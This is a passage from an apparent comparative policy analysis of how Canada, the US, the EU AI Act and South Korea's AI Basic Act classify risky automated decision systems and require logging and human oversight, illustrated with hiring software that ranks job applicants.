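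If the department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test every released version when an audit, investigation or court case makes that necessary, and to bring in outside auditors. For the hiring software, this partly opens up the provider's file on the model. A provider that wants the contract can't use trade secrecy to refuse an investigation. But the right belongs to the government, so a rejected applicant would need an investigator or a court to take up her case.

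The Secretariat's 2024 draft proposed that departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and every occasion on which a person overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. If staff at Level II can override rejections and the log shows no overrides in 5,000 cases, either the software makes very few mistakes or staff are not checking its decisions. Experiments on how well reviewers catch errors give reason to suspect the latter. The 2023 text also required departments to release source code that the government owned, with exceptions for sensitive systems, but the draft omitted that duty.

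### Who checks the answers

The department that wants the system also fills in the form. It has usually chosen the software by then and may have a backlog to clear, so it has some reason to prefer a low score. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, in an older version of the online form, displays the impact level and the scores, and teams can use it as many times as they need. This helps a team find out early which safeguards to plan for, but it also lets a team in a hurry see which answer to reconsider to lower its score.

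The Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm it took. But on risk questions, the same rule lowers the risk score when a department doesn't know how its model works, even though that ignorance is itself a risk. Suppose the provider has never told the department how its model uses protected characteristics such as sex or age, and the unknown answers are worth six of the 90 risk points. The score drops to 84, or 49.7%, which puts the system at Level II even without any mitigation points.

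This is excusable at the start of a project. Departments first complete the form when they begin the design, when much is unknown, and a rule that assumed the worst would put many harmless projects at Level IV. They have to complete it again before launch, to check that the results match what they built. That excuse mostly no longer applies by then, and a department that still can't answer a question about its own system should arguably get the highest score for it, but the instruction treats both stages the same.

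Peer review is the government's main answer to the problem of self-scoring. In the *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asks reviewers to first check the department's answers against the available evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers need at least five years' relevant experience or an equivalent, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live.

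This review is a real check that the voluntary schemes of Singapore, Australia and Japan lack, but it has gaps. The department picks the reviewer and often pays for the review. The Secretariat counts payment as a possible conflict of interest and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible" and need not reproduce its results. The department can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons.

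The more serious gap is at Level I, which requires no peer review, so a department that scores its system too low may also avoid the expert who would have noticed. The deduction for mitigation can also remove the review. A system with 49 risk points scores 29%, which puts it at Level II, where a reviewer is required. If the department credits itself with 60 mitigation points, the score falls to 24.6%, or Level I, and the system no longer needs a reviewer. Nobody outside the department then has to check whether it deserved the 60 points. The public can still read the published form, but without the supporting documents they can do little more than spot implausible answers.

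### Whether departments comply

The government has had its own doubts about compliance. In the *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat listed "increase and verify departmental compliance" as one of its goals, which suggests that compliance was incomplete or that the Secretariat could not show otherwise. The 2023 amendments had already required departments to publish both the assessment and the peer review findings before launch, when people can still object.

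In the 2024 draft, the Secretariat proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. The department would send the summary to the Secretariat before launch. The Secretariat would monitor how departments carry out the directive and publish a yearly summary of their reports. This would give someone outside the department routine information about each new system, though less than an inspection would, because the department writes the summary sent before launch.

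The draft also left out the section on consequences. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond to non-compliance with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows. That section referred to a separate government-wide framework on compliance, which presumably still applies, so the deletion may have been only editorial. But the directive never set fines or gave the public a regulator to contact.

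The government's new public register of its AI systems gives some idea of how much the published assessments cover. The Secretariat compiled the first version from assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to questions in Parliament and other existing lists. The assessments alone could not have filled the register, because many AI systems make no administrative decisions and so don't need to be assessed. But if the government has to consult its own replies to information requests to learn what AI it runs, it can't easily be sure that every system that needed a score got one. Departments can also ask an internal architecture board for exceptions to particular requirements, and the Secretariat's scope guide doesn't mention any public notice of these exceptions.

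World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Secretariat's team calls the assessment a work in progress, which seems fair. Four reviews have led to wider coverage and earlier publication, and a private company that had to review its own voluntary policy might not have gone as far. But the reviews haven't produced a count of how many systems are running at the wrong level, so it is hard to know how serious a weakness self-scoring is.

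### One category instead of four

The US government manages its own agencies' AI without a score. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, set up a single category called high-impact AI in memorandum M-25-21. A system qualified if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, a person's civil rights, safety or access to employment. OMB also listed uses that agencies should presume to be high-impact, though an agency could rebut the presumption in writing.

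Agencies had to follow the same minimum practices for every high-impact system. They had to test the system before using it, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer a way to appeal and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply and were to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements. None of these practices were required for other AI, so classifying a system as high-impact or not mattered even more than placing it at Level II or Level III in Canada.

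For awkward cases, OMB let an agency's chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer had to track each waiver and report it to OMB, and the agency had to publish a summary. A Canadian department with 60 mitigation points gets lighter duties automatically, without having to explain why they suit the system.

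If a US agency used the software on 400 applicants, it would be high-impact for the 300 automatic rejections because the score is their only basis. Consultations and privacy measures would not change that. The agency might argue that the score is not a principal basis for its decisions on the other 100, whose applications a recruiter reads, so a reviewer would need to check that argument instead of the arithmetic used in Canada. OMB's minimum practices also did not require a person to make the final decision. An agency could meet them with monitoring and an appeal and still send the 300 rejections automatically, which a Canadian department at Level III could not do.

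## The view that the law should fix duties for listed uses: the EU AI Act

The Canadian and American rules bind only government bodies, while the EU AI Act also applies to private companies. The Act lists the uses that EU legislators regard as high-risk, so companies don't judge for themselves how serious a wrongful rejection is. A company that sells or uses AI for one of these uses will have a fixed set of duties once the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

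One reason to put the duties in a statute is that the people who need the safeguards cannot bargain for them. The provider and the employer negotiate the contract for the hiring software, and the applicant never sees it. She cannot pay extra for a better log, and she has no way to tell which employers have careful reviewers.

The other reason for fixing duties in law is competition. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports a Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of each system for certain high-risk systems. A provider with 50 customers that voluntarily spent the upper figure would have to recover about €800 from each. Most of the benefit would go to applicants, so a customer might well switch to a rival that had spent nothing. If the law requires both providers to spend the money, the careful one no longer loses business by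 doing so.

Australia gives the example of ChatGPT, which is harmless for marketing emails but risky for job applications. This counts against any law that regulates a technology as a whole. The EU list mostly avoids this problem because it names uses. But it still treats every listed use as dangerous enough to need the full set of duties, and a harmful use that nobody thought of carries none of these duties until someone adds it to the list.

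### How a use becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, from its online edition of the Act, gives two routes into the high-risk category, one of which is through product safety law. Under this route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this route. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Voice control in a lift would probably fall outside the category now, while software that stops the doors closing on someone would still be high-risk.

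The other route is Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas, including education, hiring and credit scoring, which covers the employer's ranking software. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, including those used for freelance and platform work. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems, but the Commission does not apply the exemption to its example of a system that ranks candidates for vacancies.

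The provider classifies its own system, supervised by national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. Much depends on the system's intended purpose, the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Companies in Singapore also rate their own systems, but a provider under the Act has less room to choose a convenient answer. For example, a provider that advertises its software for ranking applicants can't easily deny that this is the intended purpose.

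General-purpose systems are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything, unless the provider consistently excludes the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the sales examples promote them.

If the employer ranks the 400 CVs with a general chatbot instead of specialist software, it changes the chatbot's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The 2026 amendments normally require the original provider to hand over documents and technical access in such a case, but not if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. If the chatbot's provider had done this, the employer would have to document a model it did not build, without help from the company that built it,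 and it probably couldn't comply.

The Commission reviews the list of uses every year. It can add or remove entries, subject to conditions, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is faster than passing a new law, but a new kind of harm will still usually appear some time before the list covers it.

### Ten years of documents, six months of logs

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and gives authorities enough clear information to check it. An annex sets the minimum contents. Flux Point Studios, a technology vendor, explains that under Article 18 the provider must keep this file for ten years after the system goes on the market. In the hiring case, an EU authority will be able to demand the file on the model, while PDPC only advises the employer to ask about it.

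Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The 2026 amendments extended this option to small mid-caps, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as firms that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees. Eligibility depends on the provider's size and not on the risk. Ranking software from a firm of 20 people, for example, can reject as many applicants as software from a multinational. The amended rules on quality management also allow for the provider's size, but they require the same level of protection from every provider. Japan's advice to take account of limited resources has no such condition.

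*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must support the detection of risks and substantial modifications, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. Legislators specified the logs' contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

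The Act has no such list for hiring software, so Article 12 does not expressly require a record of each applicant's score. A provider might argue that daily averages and error counts are enough to detect a risk. This argument looks weak, because nobody can use an average to investigate a suspicious rejection. But unless the separate draft standard on logging settles the point, it would be up to an authority or a court to reject the argument.

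Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If an employer rejects an applicant on 10 January and her lawyer writes in September, the employer may have deleted her log on 10 July, although the provider's file on the model will exist for years. A deployer must also keep logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which for hiring software should arguably mean as long as a rejected applicant can still bring a claim. But data protection law discourages companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and a cautious employer could use that as a reason to delete early.

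Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer, here the employer, to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use. The recruiter should then be able to learn what a score of 41 means and when not to trust it. The applicant's right to an explanation is in Article 86.

Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Among the uses in Annex III, outside assessors currently cover only biometric systems, so a provider of hiring software, for example, assesses its own system.

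### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* places most of the responsibility for human oversight on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It is particularly intended for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied, so a provider could not sensibly ignore bias in its training data and rely on the recruiter to notice the results.

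Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Software that sends rejection emails by itself has more autonomy than software that gives a recruiter a ranked list, so it should have stronger oversight even if both use the same model. Context might include the number of applicants per recruiter, or whether a rejected person can apply again next month.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product where this is technically feasible, leave suitable measures to the deployer, or do both. A built-in measure might hide a candidate's score until the recruiter has recorded her own view, or hold rejection emails until someone releases them. A measure left to the deployer might be an instruction for the employer to check 30 rejections a week. This weekly check depends on staff remembering to do it, while the software enforces the hold on emails automatically.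 But the instruction costs the provider almost nothing, and if something goes wrong the provider can blame the employer for not following it.

The people who oversee the system must have certain abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate", whichever measures the provider picks. The hiring software examples are illustrations.

| What Article 14 requires overseers to be able to do | What it could mean for the hiring software |
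|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The recruiter knows that the model learned from sales staff, and sees that scores fell sharply after an update |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to accept a ranking without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a gap between 41 and 44 means anything |
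| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She moves applicant 212 to the interview pile, or reads every CV herself for one post |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She stops the rejection emails halfway through, and the software holds the rest |

The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of these. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias, but it does not require anyone to show that they resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A provider could get credit on a checklist for a warning on the screen. A tester running an experiment could plant 20 wrong scores among the applications and count how many the recruiter corrects. If the recruiter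 corrected only four, most people would say the software had failed the experiment, even though it would pass the checklist.

Nothing in the table requires a person to approve each decision. A human over the loop could be enough for many high-risk systems. EU data protection law may still restrict decisions that a machine makes alone.

Remote biometric identification is the exception, because the deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have verified it separately. If each reviewer accepts one false match in ten and they err independently, both will accept only one in 100. If the second reviewer can see the first one's answer and usually agrees with it, the rate stays close to one in ten, so the separation matters as much as the number of reviewers.

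The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception permits weaker review where errors do some of the worst damage, because a false match in these settings can lead to an arrest or a deportation, though it might be reasonable at a busy border crossing. Article 26 limits the exception slightly by barring police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match from a "post-remote" system, which identifies people after the event, for example from recorded footage.

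### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the "necessary support". Lawyers' usual test for meaningful human involvement also includes time, which Article 26 does not mention. A recruiter with one hour to review 300 applications has 12 seconds for each. Her employer might struggle to argue that this is the necessary support, but the Act does not explicitly prohibit it.

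The employer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If the employer controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. Before an employer uses AI on its own staff, it must tell them and their representatives. A deployer whose listed system makes or assists decisions about people must also tell those people that the system is being used.

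An adviser writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds that many deployers regard such duties as "the vendor's job". Some will presumably learn that the duties are their own only when an authority asks who oversees their system.

### Proportionality applied twice

EU legislators first applied proportionality when they decided which uses to list as high-risk, a category the Commission's draft guidelines call "limited and proportionate". None of the duties described here apply to a spam filter, for example. Legislators also applied proportionality within the category through Article 14, which ties the amount of oversight to the particular system. Two listed systems both need human oversight, but one might need constant monitoring and the other a weekly check.

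The EU approach avoids the sudden jump at 59 points in Canada's scheme, and mitigation work can't remove the duties. But legislators decide only the category, and the provider largely decides how much oversight is enough. A provider of ranking software has an interest in requiring little, because customers buy the software to save recruiters' time. Canada's scheme settles more in advance, since it requires a human decision once a system reaches Level III.

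Part of the problem with Singapore's matrix therefore reappears at the second stage. But an EU provider must meet the minimum in Article 14 and record its reasoning in a file that an authority can read, and it faces penalties that must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". How much these rules help depends on whether authorities read the files, which they can't start doing until the duties apply.

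### The new dates

The original Act would have applied these duties to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation, which came into force six days before the first of those dates, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators did not change the rules on logs, instructions and human oversight in Articles 12 to 14 and 26.

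A provision on older systems adds to the effect of the delay. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, its provider and deployers are exempt unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the exemption also covers other units of the same type and model. If version 4 of the hiring software goes on sale in November 2027, the provider can still sell unchanged copies in 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but there is no such deadline for systems used by private employers.

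Under the provision, companies do not have to rebuild products that were lawful at launch, and most software changes too often to stay exempt for long. But a provider has good reason to launch before December 2027 and describe every later update as minor. It is debatable whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change of design, and retraining a ranking model could change who gets rejected.

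### The draft standard on human oversight

An engineer can't tell from the word "effective" how many seconds an overseer needs or how to test for automation bias. In EU product law, technical standards supply such details, and the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them for the high-risk duties. Once the Commission approves a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies unless they can prove otherwise, so the standard will matter more to most providers than the article.

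The draft on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still listed it as "Transparency and human oversight". Transparency now has its own draft, prEN 18229-2, and part 3 covers only human oversight. Germany's standards institute published part 3 on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for public comment until 7 October.

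DIN's contents list for the draft divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no separate heading for approving every decision in advance, although the part on biometric systems includes a clause on preventing unreviewed identifications. In the hiring case, a recruiter doing retrospective review could sample the rejections a week after the emails went out. That might reveal a fault in the model, but perhaps too late for the applicants it wrongly rejected.

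Other headings cover how quickly a person must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overload. The draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which seems to demand more than the awareness in Article 14. It limits the risk that may remain when a provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer, so a provider might not be able to rely on the weekly check of 30 rejections alone.

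The drafters still have to deal with the public comments and publish a final text, which the Commission then has to review. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued its own practical guidance on human oversight. But a provider designing a product for December 2027 has about a year left and no final standard to follow.

### Unclear classification

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded, a newsletter, reports that final adoption was due by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding even in final form, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

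The law firm Osborne Clarke warns in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) that the draft guidelines could cover more AI in regulated products than companies had assumed, and that the exemption for listed uses may be narrower than many providers think. A company that budgeted around the exemption could now face the full set of duties.

Makers of regulated products and general-purpose systems do face this uncertainty. The legislators conceded that the original definition of a safety component was unclear, and rewrote it. But uncertainty is a poor argument about hiring software, because anyone selling a tool that ranks applicants could have found recruitment in Annex III in 2024, and the draft guidelines use almost exactly this product as an example.

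### Cost against delay

The legislators accepted much of industry's case for postponement. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they blame delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities for a burden "heavier than expected", and warn that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly. This is a fair point about the technical duties, because a provider that built its logging in 2026 might have to rebuild it when the standard appears, and so pay for it twice.

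A cost of €40,400 per system is not large for a product with 50 corporate customers, but human review could cost much more. If a recruiter at each of the 50 employers spends ten hours a month reading the rejections, that comes to 6,000 hours a year. At an assumed €30 an hour, the review would cost €180,000 a year, over four times the top of the Commission's range. So the choice between approving every rejection and sampling a few probably matters more to these companies than the paperwork does.

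*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to back full enforcement of the Act. The first argument against delay is that the systems affect people in the meantime. An employer that began using newly launched ranking software in August 2026 and automatically rejected 300 applicants a month would reject 4,800 people over the 16-month delay. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, 240 of those people deserved an interview. The Act would not have prevented all 240 wrong rejections, but it would have required the employer to tell all 4,800 applicants about the software and keep logs of its use.

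Late standards also don't explain the whole delay. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software ranks them, to keep whatever logs it has for six months, or to appoint a competent recruiter to oversee the software. Legislators could have started these duties on time and postponed only those that depend on engineering detail. This would have been somewhat awkward, since an employer can't follow a provider's oversight instructions before the provider has written them. But legislators postponed almost all the duties together, and the preamble's assurance that protection will not fall is hard to reconcile with 16 months without the protection of the high-risk duties.

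### Ranking applicants under the Act

Suppose the provider launches its hiring software in January 2028 and a private employer in Lyon buys it for the 400 applicants. The provider has to keep the technical file, build in logging, write usable instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it. The employer has to name a competent recruiter as overseer, check that the CVs and test results it feeds in suit the job, and tell the applicants it is using the system on them.

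If the employer finds that women pass at two-thirds of the rate of men, it would have reason to suspect a risk to fundamental rights, and would have to suspend the software and report the problem. But the employer may never discover such a gap. The 2026 amendments allow deployers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but do not require them to look.

The provider largely determines whether anyone reads the 300 rejected applications. If it decided that the risk required the recruiter to approve each rejection, and built in a hold, the emails don't go out until the recruiter approves them. If it decided that checking a weekly sample was enough, the Act's oversight rules would let the emails go out the same night, unless an authority or the final standard required more.

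The applicant who scored 41 would at least know that software had ranked her. No AI rule in Singapore, Australia or Japan guarantees this. If the provider had put the same version on sale in November 2027, the high-risk rules would not require the employer to tell her.

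## The view that a statute should set duties but sanction lightly: South Korea

The EU has put off its high-risk duties until December 2027, but South Korea has had a comparable law in force since 22 January 2026. The AI Basic Act requires companies that supply high-impact AI to manage its risks, explain its results, protect users, supervise it and keep documents. The penalties are light, with a maximum fine of KRW 30 million (about $20,000), and the government has deferred fines for at least the first year.

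The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, calls its approach "minimum necessary regulation". In a press release quoted in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026), the ministry says the Act focuses on promoting industry and minimises obligations and sanctions. The ministry presents the Act as a foundation for Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. The law firm Bae, Kim & Lee reports in *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025) that officials held more than 70 consultations and wanted flexible, predictable rules that burden companies as little as possible.

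There is a reasonable argument for light sanctions. A Korean company covered by the Act has a legal duty that the ministry can order it to meet, whereas a Japanese company can ignore its government's guidelines without breaking any AI rule. Heavy fines in the first year would fall on companies still working out what the duties mean, and legislators can raise the fines once they know which duties work. The chair of the National Assembly's judiciary committee similarly argued for passing the bill first and amending it later.

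Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, gives a less generous account. He writes that officials have informally described the Act's promotional parts as its main aim, and the duties as a concession to win support from civic groups and progressive lawmakers. He opposed an EU-style law from the start and sits on the presidential AI council that now wants to amend the Act, so he isn't a neutral source.

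### The two-step test

As a first step, the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET's English translation, 2025) lists ten domains, including energy, medical devices, transport, school assessment, and decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, "such as employment and loan assessments". The government can add others by decree.

Being on the list is not enough, because the second step is to assess how seriously the system could affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. In the draft guidelines that Bae, Kim & Lee summarise, the ministry combines the probability of harm with its severity, then considers which right is at stake and how far the system raises the risk above the existing level. Eichen, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, says that for decisions about individuals, companies should also consider whether the decision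 makes a major change to someone's rights and whether the harm is recoverable.

The comparison with existing risk could matter a lot in hiring. In the earlier example, the software wrongly rejected 25% of the applicants who deserved an interview. If recruiters used to wrongly reject 20% of such applicants, the provider could say that its product adds only five percentage points to the error rate. That comparison helps show whether the software makes hiring worse, but all the applicants it wrongly rejected have still lost their interviews.

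The company carries out the test itself before supplying the system and must document the result. It can ask the ministry to confirm its conclusion, although Eichen notes that the confirmation does not bind a court. The legislators chose the domains, as in the EU, but the second step gives companies some of the discretion they have under Singapore's matrix.

The ministry has also drawn the category narrowly. Its guideline covers "fully automated hiring", for example, but generally leaves out systems whose output a person substantively reviews before deciding. In January 2026 the ministry said that few systems qualified apart from self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which can drive themselves without a person ready to take over. But the decree exempts self-driving cars from some or all of the five duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector, so the duties may now apply in full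 to very few products. The ministry responds that it is preparing for future risks.

### Five duties, two kinds of company

The Act regulates two kinds of "AI business operators". A developer develops and provides AI. An AI-using operator ("operator" for short) provides products or services using a developer's AI. A company can be both. The table follows Eichen's account of the ministry's guidelines.

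| Duty | Developer | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify and reduce risks from design, data and training, and give operators the records | Identify risks where the system is in use, and update them from incidents and complaints |
| Explanation | Document how the system works and what data it learned from | Publish a procedure for explanations and carry it out |
| User protection | Collect data lawfully, design safely, test, and make sure outputs are stored | Test in real conditions, take complaints, and let users object and seek redress |
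| Human supervision | Set criteria for intervention and build the means to intervene | Apply the criteria and keep the ability to pause, restart or disable the system |
| Documentation | Keep proof of these measures | Keep proof of these measures |

If a developer has already handled risk management, explanation or user protection, an operator that hasn't materially changed the system can adopt the developer's measures. The operator must still adapt them to its own circumstances, and it can't rely on the developer's human supervision or documentation. An operator that makes a significant change also becomes a developer. In the ministry's example, a company makes such a change by building a general-purpose model into a high-impact system.

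Human supervision has four parts. The developer first decides when people should step in. For the hiring software, it might require a recruiter to review any CV the model can't read properly, or the whole batch if women's pass rate falls below 80% of men's. The developer then builds error detection, diagnostic tools and an emergency stop. For the hiring software, the emergency stop should hold any unsent rejection emails. Both companies plan regular inspections and name someone to carry them out. Finally, the developer trains the operator in common errors and how to respond, and the operator trains end users.

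None of this requires a person to approve each rejection. Park argues that the ministry should have distinguished between systems that affect rights and systems that affect safety. For hiring, he would put a human in the loop and make the organisation that takes the final decision responsible for this oversight. For a power grid, he would have the developer monitor the system and act in an emergency. The ministry's list applies the same items to both, so a developer of hiring software may have to plan supervision that takes place in another organisation's office.

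### What companies must explain, publish and keep

The explanation plan covers the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, but only "to the extent technically feasible". Some limit is sensible, since a developer that had to explain everything might invent a plausible reason that had little to do with the actual result. But feasibility depends partly on the developer's own choices. A developer that ranks applicants with a weighted sum of five factors can show exactly why someone scored 41, so it must. It would have less to explain if it chose a large neural network, because it could then say that an exact account isn't feasible.

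According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), companies must publish the main elements of their risk management and explanation plans, their user protection measures, and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the system. They can post these on a website or at their premises and leave out trade secrets. Naming the supervisors gives complainants someone to write to and makes it harder for a company to claim that everyone shares responsibility for supervision.

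Companies must keep documentary proof of compliance for five years and give it to the ministry on request. The EU requires providers to keep their technical files for ten years. South Korea's five-year rule covers records of safeguards but does not expressly cover records of each decision. An investigator in 2029 could find the developer's 2026 plan for bias testing but not applicant 212's score, unless the developer had kept its outputs that long.

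### Orders first, fines later

If a developer neglects the five duties, the ministry must first order it to stop or correct the violation, and can fine it up to KRW 30 million only if it disobeys, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. The ministry can impose the same fine without a prior order if a company fails to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI. Companies must only "endeavor" to carry out the impact assessment and face no penalty for skipping it, but public bodies must give priority to products that have undergone one.

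A provider with 50 customers could recover the maximum fine of about $20,000 by charging each customer KRW 600,000 (about $400). The order is the stronger sanction, because a provider that has to withdraw its software loses far more than the fine. But the ministry has to learn of the violation before it can issue an order, and a company that expects only an order has little financial reason to comply before one arrives.

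The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, describes a current grace period of at least a year in which the ministry generally defers investigations as well as fines. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. Lawyers disagree on whether the ministry will issue corrective orders during this period. Eichen writes that it keeps the power to do so, while Shin & Kim include orders among the measures it has deferred. Discriminatory hiring software might count as a human rights violation, but without routine investigations the ministry would probably depend on a victim or a journalist to discover it.

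### The first year

With enforcement on hold, the ministry has mostly been answering questions. Its help desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, 212 of them about transparency (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Eight months after the Act took effect, and with the detailed guidelines already published, companies were still confused about how to label AI output and which systems were high-impact.

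Amendments to the Act that took effect on 21 July mainly encourage public bodies to adopt AI. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine further bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would extend the high-impact category beyond hiring to systems that heavily influence job placement, task allocation and personnel management. In August the government announced national AI ethics principles, which Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, describes as closer to a declaration of values than to enforceable rules.

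### Whom the Act protects

Civic groups have campaigned against the Act for years. They wanted bans on certain uses, as in the EU, and when the Act took effect they said it ignored citizens' safety and human rights. The strongest evidence for their complaint is the definition of a "user" as anyone who receives an AI product or service. The ministry's guidelines count hospitals, employers and other organisations that deploy AI as users. A hospital that buys diagnostic software therefore has no duties as an operator, and the developer must protect it. The patient is neither an operator nor a user. Only the impact assessment, which carries no penalty, expressly covers everyone the system affects.

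Park makes the same criticism, although he wants lighter regulation than the civic groups do. He argues that the ministry was trying to spare deployers across the economy, and moved their duties to developers and resellers to avoid amending the statute. This can leave a small reseller responsible for protecting a large employer that has more bargaining power and far more control over how the software is used. The guidelines also recommend considering affected people and asking for their views every three or six months, but a recommendation gives an applicant little to rely on.

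Industry complains that the Act covers too much. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, an American technology think tank, asked legislators to narrow the definition of an AI system to technology that creates new governance problems. According to 박동해's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026), the Federation of Korean Industries proposed 19 changes in October 2026 and objected to rules that treat a company's internal AI like a service for customers.

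Business groups worry that the Act covers internal AI, while its critics worry that deployers escape its duties. The text supports both worries. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer 이광욱 (2026) advises that internal use does not automatically make a company an operator. In *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 김 (2026) reports a warning from Kang Ji-won of Bae, Kim & Lee about a bank that screens loans with AI it built itself. Because the bank provides loans rather than AI, it could argue that it is neither a developer nor an operator and need not tell borrowers about the AI. Kang said the government should rule this argument out, but did not say it was correct. A court might reject the argument, because the guidelines don't bind judges and Park thinks the statute's wording fits deployers better than resellers.

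Legislators could address both complaints by defining fewer systems as high-impact while still giving duties to whoever uses them to make decisions about people. A bank that uses AI to reject borrowers would then have duties, while a company that only summarises its own meetings with it would not. The presidential AI council has already conceded, in an action plan that Park helped to shape, that the regulatory provisions "lack clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency".

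### Ranking applicants in Seoul

Suppose the provider sells its software directly to a private employer in Seoul, which uses it on the 400 applicants. Hiring is a listed domain, and the software rejects 300 people without human review, so it is probably high-impact. The provider is both developer and operator. It must carry out all five duties, publish the name of the person who supervises the system, and keep its documents for five years.

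It also has to give the user advance notice that the product uses AI, but the user here is the employer, and a line in the sales contract is enough. The employer already knows it bought an AI product. The applicant who scored 41 may never find out that AI was used. The explanation plan has the same flaw, since the provider owes its explanations to the employer. On the ministry's reading, the Act does not require the employer to tell the applicant anything or to appoint anyone to check the 300 rejections.

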